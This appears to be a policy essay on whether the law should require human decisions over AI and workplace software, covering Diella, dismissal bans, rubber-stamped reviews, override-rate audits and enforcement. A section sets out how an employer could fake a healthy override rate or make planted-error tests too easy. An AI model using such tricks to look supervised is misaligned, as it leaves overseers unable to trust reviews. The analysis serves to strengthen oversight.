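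There is no well-documented case of Diella awarding or refusing a contract. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper published eight months after the appointment, still describes the procurement role as something the prime minister had announced. The government has also planned 83 AI assistants, which Rama says will serve each of his 83 allies in parliament. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault lists their jobs as transcribing sessions, briefing members on what they missed and suggesting responses in debates. These jobs are advisory because members can ignore what the assistants produce.

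If Diella did begin to choose winners, companies couldn't bribe it, but they might try to bribe or otherwise influence whoever writes the scoring criteria or enters the data. For instance, an official could write criteria for a road contract that gave extra points for owning a particular machine, knowing that only a friend's company owned one. The system could apply those criteria impartially and still give the friend the contract. Losing bidders would need to see the criteria and be able to appeal to a person who could cancel the award.

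The best evidence of who is responsible for Diella is a lawsuit over its image and voice. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, saying it used her image and voice for the minister without her consent. Suing Diella itself would have been no use because it has no money and no legal existence.

### When a person signs what the agent proposes

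A ban on AI systems holding office would apply to Diella if it covered governments as well as companies. It would also stop a company from listing an agent as its only director, so creditors and employees would always have a named person to hold responsible. Because that person could be sued or disqualified, they would have a reason to check what they sign.

A ban on AI systems holding office would miss an agent that makes the decisions without holding one. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned about forty years ago that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. The ban would require such a company to keep one human, but that person's signature would make the paperwork look even more normal.

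Suppose a chain has 500 shops, each run by an AI agent, and one human manager who signs off on the agents' decisions about staff. If each agent proposes 12 decisions a week, she has 6,000 to approve. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 seconds for each, about as long as the content moderators in India had for a post. All the shops would comply with Ohio's bill, even though the agents would be running them.

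Personal liability might slow her down. Directors can usually defend a bad decision by showing that they relied in good faith on a report from an officer or an expert. If an AI system can't legally be an officer, a court might be less willing to accept that defense when she relied on an AI system's report. But shop managers rarely face that kind of liability, and a company could pay someone a good salary to take the risk.

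Legislators could instead apply the rule to a manager's work rather than the title. But a law that barred AI from doing anything a manager does would also forbid ordinary rostering software, especially with a definition of AI as broad as Ohio's. A narrower law could let an agent run the roster and order supplies, but require a person to decide whether to reject an applicant after an interview or dismiss an employee. At Andon Market, that person would have had one dismissal to consider in more than four months, and plenty of time to ask the employee why they kept arriving late.

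## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision

Most of the rules described so far assume that a human decision is worth having, but even people who want such rules disagree about why. In 2023, Adams-Prassl and four colleagues proposed a ban on automated dismissal. Two years later, in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) asked whether a general right to a human decision should exist at all. The two positions are compatible only if dismissal differs from the many other decisions that software makes about people.

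To test the arguments, suppose the depot replaces its crude score with a much better system. Over several years the system recommends dismissing 100 packers and is wrong about 10 of them. The shift manager, deciding alone, would have wrongly dismissed 20. Some arguments for a human decision fail in that case, because they were objections to bad software. They may still justify a law now, since much workplace software is bad, but less so as the software improves.

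### Who makes fewer mistakes

The simplest argument for requiring a human decision is that software makes mistakes about people. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

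Huq, an American law professor who writes here about decisions by the state, thinks the story is misleading because we should count all the wrongful decisions a system produces, with and without human review, not just the one that somebody caught. Huq argues that software often makes fewer mistakes overall on tasks that people can also do, and that people who overrule it can make things worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines that had worked like a simple algorithm. By one estimate, the differences between judges then doubled, and a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive six months more. Some studies also found that racial gaps widened.

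Managers can be just as arbitrary, and a packer whose supervisor dislikes her may well be safer with a score. But the comparison with sentencing isn't exact, because judges could make sentences longer as well as shorter. Suppose the depot's manager can only stop dismissals. She spares five of the ten packers the system was wrong about, but also nine of the 90 who were doing badly. Total mistakes rise from 10 to 14, as Huq would expect, while wrongful dismissals fall from 10 to 5. Her review is worthwhile if wrongly dismissing a packer is more than 1.8 times as bad as keeping a slow one, and most people would probably say it is. But if she can also dismiss packers whom the system would have kept, her own prejudices again affect who is dismissed, and the advantage may disappear.

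An employer would also struggle to prove that its system was this accurate. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that when a judge jails a defendant because a program predicts a new arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, the depot never learns whether a dismissed packer would have improved. It could keep a random half of the packers the system selects for dismissal to see whether they improve, but few employers would pay for that experiment.

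Huq accepts that employers should stop using machines to evaluate people if nothing measurable tracks how well they do the job. Huq also thinks that machines shouldn't make morally charged judgments, now or in the foreseeable future. A ban based on what machines can't do may not last long, however. Huq's view was reasonable for the prediction tools of 2020, but it is harder to rely on now that an AI agent can read a staff handbook, listen to an excuse and recommend a warning.

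### When a human requirement gets in the way

Lobel (2024), an employment law scholar, goes further in *Automation Rights*, arguing that people should have a right to demand an automated decision where software outperforms humans, and that organisations should have a duty to provide one. Lobel complains that lawmakers compare AI with perfection instead of with the people it would replace. A fair comparison would cover performance, the number of people each can serve, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, the prospects for improvement, and liability.

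Managers would do badly on some of these. A manager who dislikes a packer leaves no record of it, whereas an auditor can rerun a scoring program with the packer's details changed. But some of Lobel's evidence is more disputed than the essay suggests. Lobel credits COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, with reducing racial bias overall. Huq notes that such programs can't make all the common measures of false alarms equal across racial groups at once, so whether a program counts as fair depends partly on the measure.

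Lobel's best examples of human involvement doing harm come from transport. International rules let aircraft fly with as little as a thousand feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough. In California, Governor Newsom twice vetoed bills that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks, and Lobel agrees that a human override could make the roads less safe. Newsom also vetoed the first No Robo Bosses bill, SB 7, in 2025, but signed its narrower successor, SB 947, in 2026. Treating trucks and dismissals differently is consistent, because a truck has to react in a fraction of a second and a dismissal can wait until the next day. Lobel's argument is also about achieving "agreed upon goals". Everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash, but a depot and its packers may disagree about how to weigh speed against helping a new colleague.

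Automation is most attractive when it gives people something they are entitled to. Lobel cites a proposal to clear eligible criminal records automatically, so that people no longer have to apply. Requiring an official to approve each clearance would only delay it. A ban should therefore apply to decisions that harm people and allow software to grant benefits.

Even a narrower ban could discourage the use of better tools. A depot that has to pay for human review may buy a cheaper system and test it less. Or it may drop the software and let the manager dismiss people on a hunch, which a rule against automated decisions would not prevent. If she is wrong twice as often as the software, the packers will be worse off. This is a good reason to keep ordinary protection against unfair dismissal, but a weak reason to allow the automatic email, because the law can require a human decision and still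 let the manager use the best system available.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that some machine decisions would be unjust even if human experts agreed that they were right. It holds that when a person's fundamental interests are at stake, respect for her dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. The paper builds on Darwall's work on how people are accountable to one another. Its argument passes the accuracy test because it assumes that the machine is correct.

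The paper's argument especially concerns decisions about life and liberty, so it is stronger for a prison sentence than for a dismissal. A packer who loses her job may also lose her home, but she can usually look for other work. The argument would be hard to extend to next week's work roster.

Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified than automated ones. A person applying for welfare may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in minutes and may dislike her. Some people find a machine less humiliating, and users of the therapy chatbot Woebot have said it is easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. That is a fair point about how decisions feel, but *Bearing the Moral Weight* is about whether somebody takes responsibility for them. By that standard, a manager who approves forty dismissals in ten minutes is hardly better than an automatic dismissal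 email.

A more serious difficulty is that the more accurate the system is, the harder it is for the manager to answer for individual decisions. If she knows that the system is wrong half as often as she is, she has good reason to follow it. The only honest explanation she can give a packer may then be that the system is usually right. She can answer for her policy of trusting it, but not for her judgement of this packer. She could give a better explanation if the system gave reasons she could check. If it can't, insisting that she decide for herself would mean 20 wrongful dismissals instead of 10, and it is hard to see why the ten additional packers who were wrongly dismissed should accept that for the sake of their dignity.

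The legal version of the argument is easier to satisfy. In their 2023 blueprint, Adams-Prassl and colleagues explain that employment law attaches duties to whoever exercises an employer's powers, and bought-in software makes it harder to tell who that is. A court can hold the depot liable for whatever its system does, and the law should make this clear. But liability helps only packers who sue, and only after they have lost their jobs. Someone has to be responsible however accurate the system is, so the argument supports clear liability in every case. It supports requiring a human decision only where compensation would come too late to repair the harm.

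### Power that nobody can contest

Lazar's objection to unaccountable power would also hold if that power were used without mistakes. Lazar says people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. The objection rests on the risk of wrongful interference, on people's standing as equals, and on a community's ability to govern itself. It does not rely on what political philosophers in the republican tradition call domination, which is being able to interfere arbitrarily in another person's life, whether or not one does. Power over others therefore needs a good purpose, a proper procedure and the right people in charge, and accuracy helps only with the purpose.

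One counterexample is that most patients would prefer a treatment that works better, even if nobody can explain why, to a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has safeguards often missing elsewhere. Researchers can test a drug in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the treatment to work. The depot and the packer, by contrast, have partly opposed interests, because the depot may save money by dismissing her.

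Another objection is that packers never chose their human manager. Lazar assumes that the authority to govern should come from the people it governs, and many ordinary workplaces fail that standard with or without software. The standards relax as the stakes fall, and Lazar is mainly concerned with governments and large platforms. But automation makes the existing problem worse by concentrating power. Lazar gives the example of the company behind COMPAS, whose chief executive can influence bail decisions in many places by choosing one definition of fairness over another. If a chain of 100 depots has 100 managers, they will make different mistakes, and a packer dismissed by one may find work with another. A single system used across the chain may reject the same kind of person everywhere, even if it makes fewer mistakes in total.

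However, the argument doesn't necessarily require a human to decide each case. The procedure Lazar describes requires rules that people can know in advance, similar treatment of similar cases, a chance to see the evidence and reply, and a way to remove those who abuse their power. Software could in principle meet many of these requirements, and having a person merely apply a bad rule doesn't meet them. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of demands to repay benefits, based on a method of income averaging that the government had no right to use. A clerk approving each letter under the same rule would probably have sent most of them anyway, so people needed to challenge the rule itself.

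In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their criticism has less force against Lazar, who wants the public to be able to get an explanation on demand rather than receive one with every decision. Such an explanation can often describe the system as a whole. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems.

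A packer contesting her dismissal might agree that she packed few parcels but argue that training a colleague should count as work. Recalculating the score wouldn't answer her, because she disputes what it measures. Somebody who can change the rule has to hear her argument. But this could happen at an appeal, so Lazar's reasoning supports human involvement without showing that it must come before the decision. The case for involving a human beforehand also depends on a practical point, that a month without wages may do damage a successful appeal can't undo.

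### Exceptions and mercy

Adams-Prassl and colleagues warn that taking people out of management decisions removes flexibility and empathy. Solove and Matsumi (2023) make a similar point in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that those who would automate decisions because people are so flawed overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about human beings.

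Making an exception is different from showing mercy. The packer who spent the week training a colleague deserves an exception, because the score misdescribes her work. Another packer may really have been slow because her father was dying, and the depot might keep her out of kindness even if its rules allow it to dismiss her. A better system could handle many exceptions, for example by recording training hours, so the argument from exceptions weakens as accuracy improves. The argument from mercy does not, because the manager already knows that the score is right.

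Huq objects that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. Managers may also be kinder to people they like and apply the rule strictly to a packer without friends. Both points are true, but people can have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it, just as a prisoner can petition for a pardon without being entitled to one. So a packer could have a right to speak to someone who can say yes. To limit favouritism, the depot could record who was spared and why, and have someone outside the team compare the cases.

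The argument from mercy seems too weak to support a ban on its own, because a private employer generally has no duty to show mercy. It somewhat strengthens the case for a human decision when the harm is severe. When a packer starts late or misses a target, a predictable rule may serve them better than a manager's sympathy.

### What workers would choose

Neither side offers much evidence from workers. *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a strong preference among some people for having a human make, or at least review, important decisions about them. It suggests that being subject to a machine's decision can imply, at least to some people, that the machine ranks above them. Huq mentions a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but virtual care can include seeing a human doctor on a screen,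 so the survey provides little evidence about attitudes toward machines.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Araujo and colleagues to argue that people sometimes prefer an AI to decide when impartiality is critical. One would expect this at work, where packers have reason to want a fair manager to decide but may prefer the score if they have watched promotions go to the manager's friends.

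People may also prefer human decisions even when those decisions serve them worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes, and found far fewer after going back to human judgement. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, which supports Huq's position, suggests that the public may in time call for decisions by AI. This may happen, but people who have just lost their jobs may be the last to change their minds.

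Workers' preferences may depend on whether they had a say in the system's design. When the telecommunications company BT designed software to assign repair jobs, it took advice from the mobile workers who would use it. According to Adams-Prassl's 2026 policy blueprint, the software matched workers to jobs more accurately and saved money, while workers could still influence their schedules. This single favourable example suggests that some workers accept software that assigns their work if they have helped to shape it, but it does not show whether they would accept software that could dismiss them.

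If each worker could choose between a human and a machine decision-maker, a packer who needs the job might choose whichever the depot prefers. For the same reason, the 2023 blueprint wouldn't let employers use workers' consent to justify these systems. Workers' representatives could negotiate the choice for everyone, with less risk to any one packer.

### A ban on automated dismissal without a general right

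In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Adams-Prassl concludes that the general right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity. One rule can't suit consumer credit, health care and employment equally well. The paper recommends involving people at other stages. They can help design the system before it makes decisions, challenge a result afterwards, and review the system's effects as a whole from "above the loop".

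Adams-Prassl has nevertheless continued to propose a ban on automated dismissal. The 2025 outline suggests that the law could ban some automated decisions entirely, with dismissal as its example, and the 2026 blueprint would forbid automated dismissal in all circumstances. The 2023 version gives three reasons for singling out dismissal: it is uniquely harmful, the law already has to identify when it happens, and the exceptions to Article 22 leave doubt about whether software may do it. It also predicts that reviewers will take more care if they have fewer decisions to review.

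The third reason applies only to European law, but the others are persuasive. They also fit the arguments that would still hold if the system were more accurate, which are strongest when a decision does serious harm that is hard to reverse. Hiring is the weak point, because an applicant rejected by software may lose as much as a packer dismissed by it, yet the ban wouldn't cover her. She could ask for an explanation and a review, but only if she knew that software had rejected her. Requiring a person to read every application might be unworkable for an employer that receives thousands, so cost is part of the reason for treating hiring differently.

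Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed data and must meet its industry's usual performance standards, with protections for due process, privacy and equality. Such a right would probably prevent more mistakes than a hurried human reviewer does. But an individual worker can't test a system, so regulators or unions would have to do much of the work of enforcing the right.

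A well-calibrated system can also be wrong about a particular person. The depot's improved system might satisfy Huq's standard and still wrongly dismiss ten packers. The blueprints by Adams-Prassl and colleagues would give each of them a right to written reasons, a discussion with a competent person, and a correction if the facts were wrong. The law could require the depot both to test the system and to have someone hear each packer before dismissing her. Since the depot can't know in advance which ten dismissals are mistakes, it would have to hear all 100 packers, which would take 100 hours over several years at an hour each.

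## One dismissal tested against five wordings of a ban

Even if a law guarantees workers a human decision, an employer can leave the human very little time to make it. In an invented case, a company runs warehouses in several cities, and its software holds pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, to a target of 100 items an hour. One picker has averaged 71 for four weeks, so the software flags her as too slow and drafts a dismissal letter. Her manager has 30 seconds per file. His screen shows her average, the target and the letter, with a button to approve it and a box for his reasons if he doesn't. He clicks "approve". The screen doesn't show that she spent those four weeks in the heavy-goods aisle, where nobody reaches 100.

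The first four wordings in the table come from laws and bills already described, and the last is about the broadest ban anyone could write. Suppose each covered her warehouse, although the EU's rule on decisions by a human being protects only platform workers.

| Wording | Does it catch this dismissal? | How the company could comply on paper | Harmless tools it also catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solely automated decision | Probably | A written procedure telling managers to consider every file | Hardly any |
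| Human corroboration if the employer relied primarily on software | Yes, but the dismissal may stand | The manager checks her average against the scan records | Few, such as simple attendance counters |
| A human being must take the decision | Doubtful | The manager's name on the letter | Few, such as safety lock-outs |
| No AI may hold a managerial post | No | Nothing needs to change | None, or rota software on a broad reading of "manager" |
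| No binding instruction from software | Unclear | Call every instruction a suggestion | Rotas, traffic lights and some route planners |

### Whether thirty seconds is a human decision

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes almost the same conduct in recruitment. In a case study in its *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped those rejections, which makes them solely automated. Most employers the ICO spoke to had believed their tools only supported decisions. The picker's manager did much the same as the hiring manager, so a ban on solely automated decisions should cover the dismissal.

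The manager does have a defence. According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should step in before the decision takes effect, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system and take the relevant data into account. He can satisfy most of this on paper, but he fails on the data because he knows nothing about the aisle. The ICO sets no minimum time for a review, and it accepts as meaningful an HR manager's check of clocking-in records before a warning for lateness. That check might take only thirty seconds, but finding out why somebody was slow takes longer.

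The same draft may contain a loophole, because it distinguishes a system that evaluates people from one that only applies a rule set by a human, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. The company could argue that its directors decided in advance to dismiss anyone who averages below 75 for four weeks, and that the software only carries out their decision. The argument is weak, because the software is evaluating the picker's performance, and the ICO also holds that designing a system doesn't count as taking part in its decisions. But if a court accepted it, the crudest systems, like the depot's threshold of 60, would be the easiest to exempt.

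Under California's wording, the company could hardly deny that it relied primarily on software that measured her, flagged her and wrote the letter, so it would need a person to corroborate the decision. But the reviewer is allowed to use the data behind the software's output, and the scan records confirm an average of 71, so a lenient court might accept the 30-second review as corroboration.

The EU Directive's phrase "taken by a human being" is harder to apply. A literal reading allows the dismissal, because the picker would have kept her job if the manager hadn't clicked, but a reading based on the phrase's purpose probably forbids it.

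### Job titles and instructions

The ban on AI managers does not cover this case, because the manager is human and nobody has appointed the software to any position. Even if the company removed the "approve" button and sent the letters automatically, it would still have a good argument that the software was only a tool. This wording mostly affects businesses that advertise an AI boss, as Andon Market does.

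Even the broadest ban might not cover the dismissal, because a letter ending the picker's contract doesn't instruct her to do anything. The ban would cover the target of 100 items an hour, since she can lose her job for missing it. Without a target from the software, the company might not have flagged her, though a supervisor could set the same target.

Her lawyer could argue instead that the software was instructing the manager. He has to give reasons only when he refuses its recommendation, which is a burden when he has 30 seconds per file. But the company could answer this argument by removing the box where he enters his reasons. It could also rename the pick list "suggested order" and go on measuring everyone's speed.

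### Route planners, rotas and traffic lights

Even the broadest ban does not cover a route planner that a driver may ignore, but it applies once her employer penalises her for taking another road. It also applies to rota software, even a program that only shares out weekend shifts equally, because people have to work the shifts it gives them. Software also controls many traffic lights. A red light is a binding instruction enforced by fines, so a literal ban would mean replacing those lights with police officers.

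Lawmakers could list exemptions, but they would have to keep adding to the list. A better dividing line is the ICO's idea of whether a decision involves evaluating someone's personal information. A traffic light stops whoever arrives, whatever their driving record. Software that shares out weekends equally doesn't evaluate anyone either, but software that gives the best shifts to the fastest pickers does. The line works less well for the pace of work, because a pick list can require people to work very hard without evaluating any of them. Limiting pace would still require something like California's quota law.

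The narrower wordings catch few harmless tools because they cover so little. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the ICO's guidance addresses "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. Even so, if the Directive's rule on suspending and restricting people applied to warehouses, it might catch a forklift that won't start once its driver's safety certificate has expired. Few people would want that driver to keep working while waiting for a manager to read the file.

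### Ten overrides in a thousand files

Under most of these wordings, the result depends on whether the manager really reviewed the file. A careful manager might also have approved it, so looking at a thousand files gives a much better idea of whether the reviews are real than looking at one.

Suppose the company's software recommends 1,000 dismissals over several years. Auditors later re-examine them all and find that 80 recommendations were wrong, an error rate of 8%. The managers overturned 10, an override rate of 1%. Even if all 10 were among the wrong ones, the managers caught only one mistake in eight and let 70 wrong dismissals stand. If some of the pickers they spared really were slow, they caught even fewer mistakes.

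Managers who examined the files and could recognise the mistakes would have overturned about 80. An override rate far below the error rate therefore suggests rubber-stamping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, recommends comparing the two rates for this reason. By its standard, a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its decisions at all, whatever the official procedure.

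A more innocent explanation is that the managers tried but lacked the information. The picker's manager could have studied his screen for an hour without learning about the heavy-goods aisle. In that case the fault lies with whoever designed the screen, but the review protected her no better. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but don't give people the means to exercise it.

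Auditors can check a sample of the files instead of all of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, gives 10% as an example sampling rate. If the auditors drew 100 of the 1,000 files at random and found eight wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 3.5% and 15%. Even the lower figure is more than three times the override rate.

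The method doesn't work for a small employer. With 12 recommended dismissals and an 8% error rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the 12 is wrong, so a manager who overturned nothing may have done everything right.

Auditors also need to know more than the manager did. If they only compare the letters with the scan records, they will mark the picker's file as correct and report a lower error rate. They should talk to her or her supervisor and form a view before they see what the software recommended, because a recommendation can influence an auditor as easily as it can influence a manager.

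### How to fake a healthy override rate

An employer that knows officials look at the override rate has a reason to raise it. The simplest way is to tell managers to reject 8% of the files. The table compares this with two other ways of handling the same 1,000 files.

| What the managers do | Override rate | Wrong dismissals stopped | Wrong dismissals that stand | Slow pickers spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
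| Overturn 10, all of them mistakes | 1% | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Overturn 80 at random | 8% | about 6 | about 74 | about 74 |
| Review carefully and overturn 80 | 8% | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The figures for the careful managers are invented, but those for random rejection follow from arithmetic, because on average 8% of 80 randomly chosen files will be wrong. Random rejection produces an override rate that looks perfect, but it protects fewer pickers than the managers who overturned only 10 files.

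Other tricks are harder to spot. The software could draft 70 extra letters for people who had already resigned, to give managers something obvious to reject. Added to the 10 real overrides, these rejections would raise the rate to 7.5% without helping anybody. The company could count a corrected leaving date as an override, or spare a picker on Monday and dismiss her the following week. It could also shrink the other figure in the comparison by defining "wrong" so narrowly that only arithmetic mistakes count.

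For reasons like these, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections. Even if managers' overrides are genuine, a rate of 8% reflects poorly on the software, because by the EDPS's standard an organisation shouldn't use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. An employer could therefore face criticism for a high or a low override rate, and only an audit of the files can show whether the problem lies with the managers or the software.

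### Tests with planted errors

The company could test its managers more directly by planting errors, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text, calls "mystery shopping". If it plants 20 wrong dismissals and the managers catch three, their catch rate is 15%, and the company can learn this without re-examining a thousand old files.

The authority also suggests mixing in random people whom the software didn't select. This would be an especially good test in the warehouse, because a manager who approves the dismissal of a picker who meets her target can't blame a subtle mistake in the data. The company would have to make sure that no test letter reached anyone.

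Employers could make these tests too easy. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people checking emissions figures caught most misread digits but missed most figures that didn't fit the definition they had been given. A company that planted only misread digits would get misleadingly good results, so an outside auditor should choose the errors and include some that resemble the picker's.

How an employer records overrides can also discourage them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the staff handbook warned advisers that the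 system recorded every change. A trainer told them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing all overrides. That is sensible only if somebody also examines approvals, which its advice on sampling different kinds of outcome seems meant to ensure. Otherwise the picker's manager would learn that only overrides get questioned. The checklist has other useful suggestions for his warehouse, including a maximum workload per shift, a second independent reviewer for decisions with legal effects, and the power to stop the whole system if he suspects a general fault.

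The checklist is a self-assessment, and the EDPS warns that it isn't a formal test of compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but don't show whether reviewers catch mistakes, and experiments on the actual reviewers, which do show this but require people who know how to run them. For a company that dismisses hundreds of people, the expense of an experiment seems reasonable.

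None of this guidance binds employers as a statute does. The ICO's text was still a draft in March 2026. The Dutch authority published its final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

### Logs, courts, unions and fines

Someone outside the company also needs a way to obtain this evidence and act on it.

| Means of enforcement | What it could do about the picker's dismissal | Main weakness |
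|---|---|---|
| Logs | Show that the manager had the file open for 30 seconds, and what was on his screen | He can leave a file open while he does something else |
| Burden of proof on the employer | Make the company show what he examined | Helps only once somebody brings a case |
| Inspections | Examine files that nobody has complained about | Officials need time and expertise |
| Union access to data | Reveal that many dismissed pickers worked in the same aisle | Many warehouses have no union |
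| Private claims | Win her compensation, and perhaps her job | She may not know that software was involved |
| Penalties | Make a real review cheaper than a fake one | Often too small or too rare |

Logs are easy to keep, because the software already registers every click. The ICO advises organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. Time spent is easy to inflate, so the log should also show which records the manager opened and whether he contacted anyone. Logs work best if the employer has the burden of proof, because if the picker had to prove that nobody reviewed her case, the company would benefit from a missing log.

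Inspections and union access can reveal patterns that no single file contains. Suppose the tenth of pickers who work in the heavy-goods aisle account for half of the dismissals. A union with data for the whole warehouse could quickly notice this. Adams-Prassl proposes giving workers' representatives continuing access to consenting workers' individual data in machine-readable form, and a right to bring collective claims. California's privacy law already lets unions request data on workers' behalf, according to Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy. Requiring consent is a practical problem here because the union would have to find people who no longer work at the warehouse.

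An inspector can examine the files without anyone's consent and without waiting for a complaint. At an hour per file, a sample of 100 would take one inspector about two and a half weeks, which is feasible for one large company but not for every warehouse in a country. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy suggests that agencies and worker organisations jointly check whether AI that governments buy complies with the rules. The same arrangement could be used in private warehouses, with the union telling the inspector where to look.

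One advantage of private claims is that the money goes to the picker. But mistakes can be common even when claims are rare. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. A dismissed picker looking for work, for example, may not want a reputation for suing employers.

The right size for a penalty depends on what the company saves. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour and a manager's time costs $60 an hour. By allowing 30 seconds instead, the company saves $29.50 per file, or $29,500 on 1,000 files. At $500 per violation, the sum in California's Act, the company loses money once officials penalise 60 files. If every missing review is a violation, officials need to catch 6% of them. If only the 70 wrong dismissals count, they need to catch 60 of the 70, which is hardly realistic.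 The ban should therefore treat every failure to review as a violation, even when the picker really was slow.

Compensation changes the calculation more. If a wrongly dismissed picker can recover $10,000 in lost wages, three successful claims cost the company more than it saved on all 1,000 files. A fine based on worldwide turnover could be far larger, but it may come too late to influence whoever set the 30-second limit. Uber's fine, for example, came four years after the period it covered.
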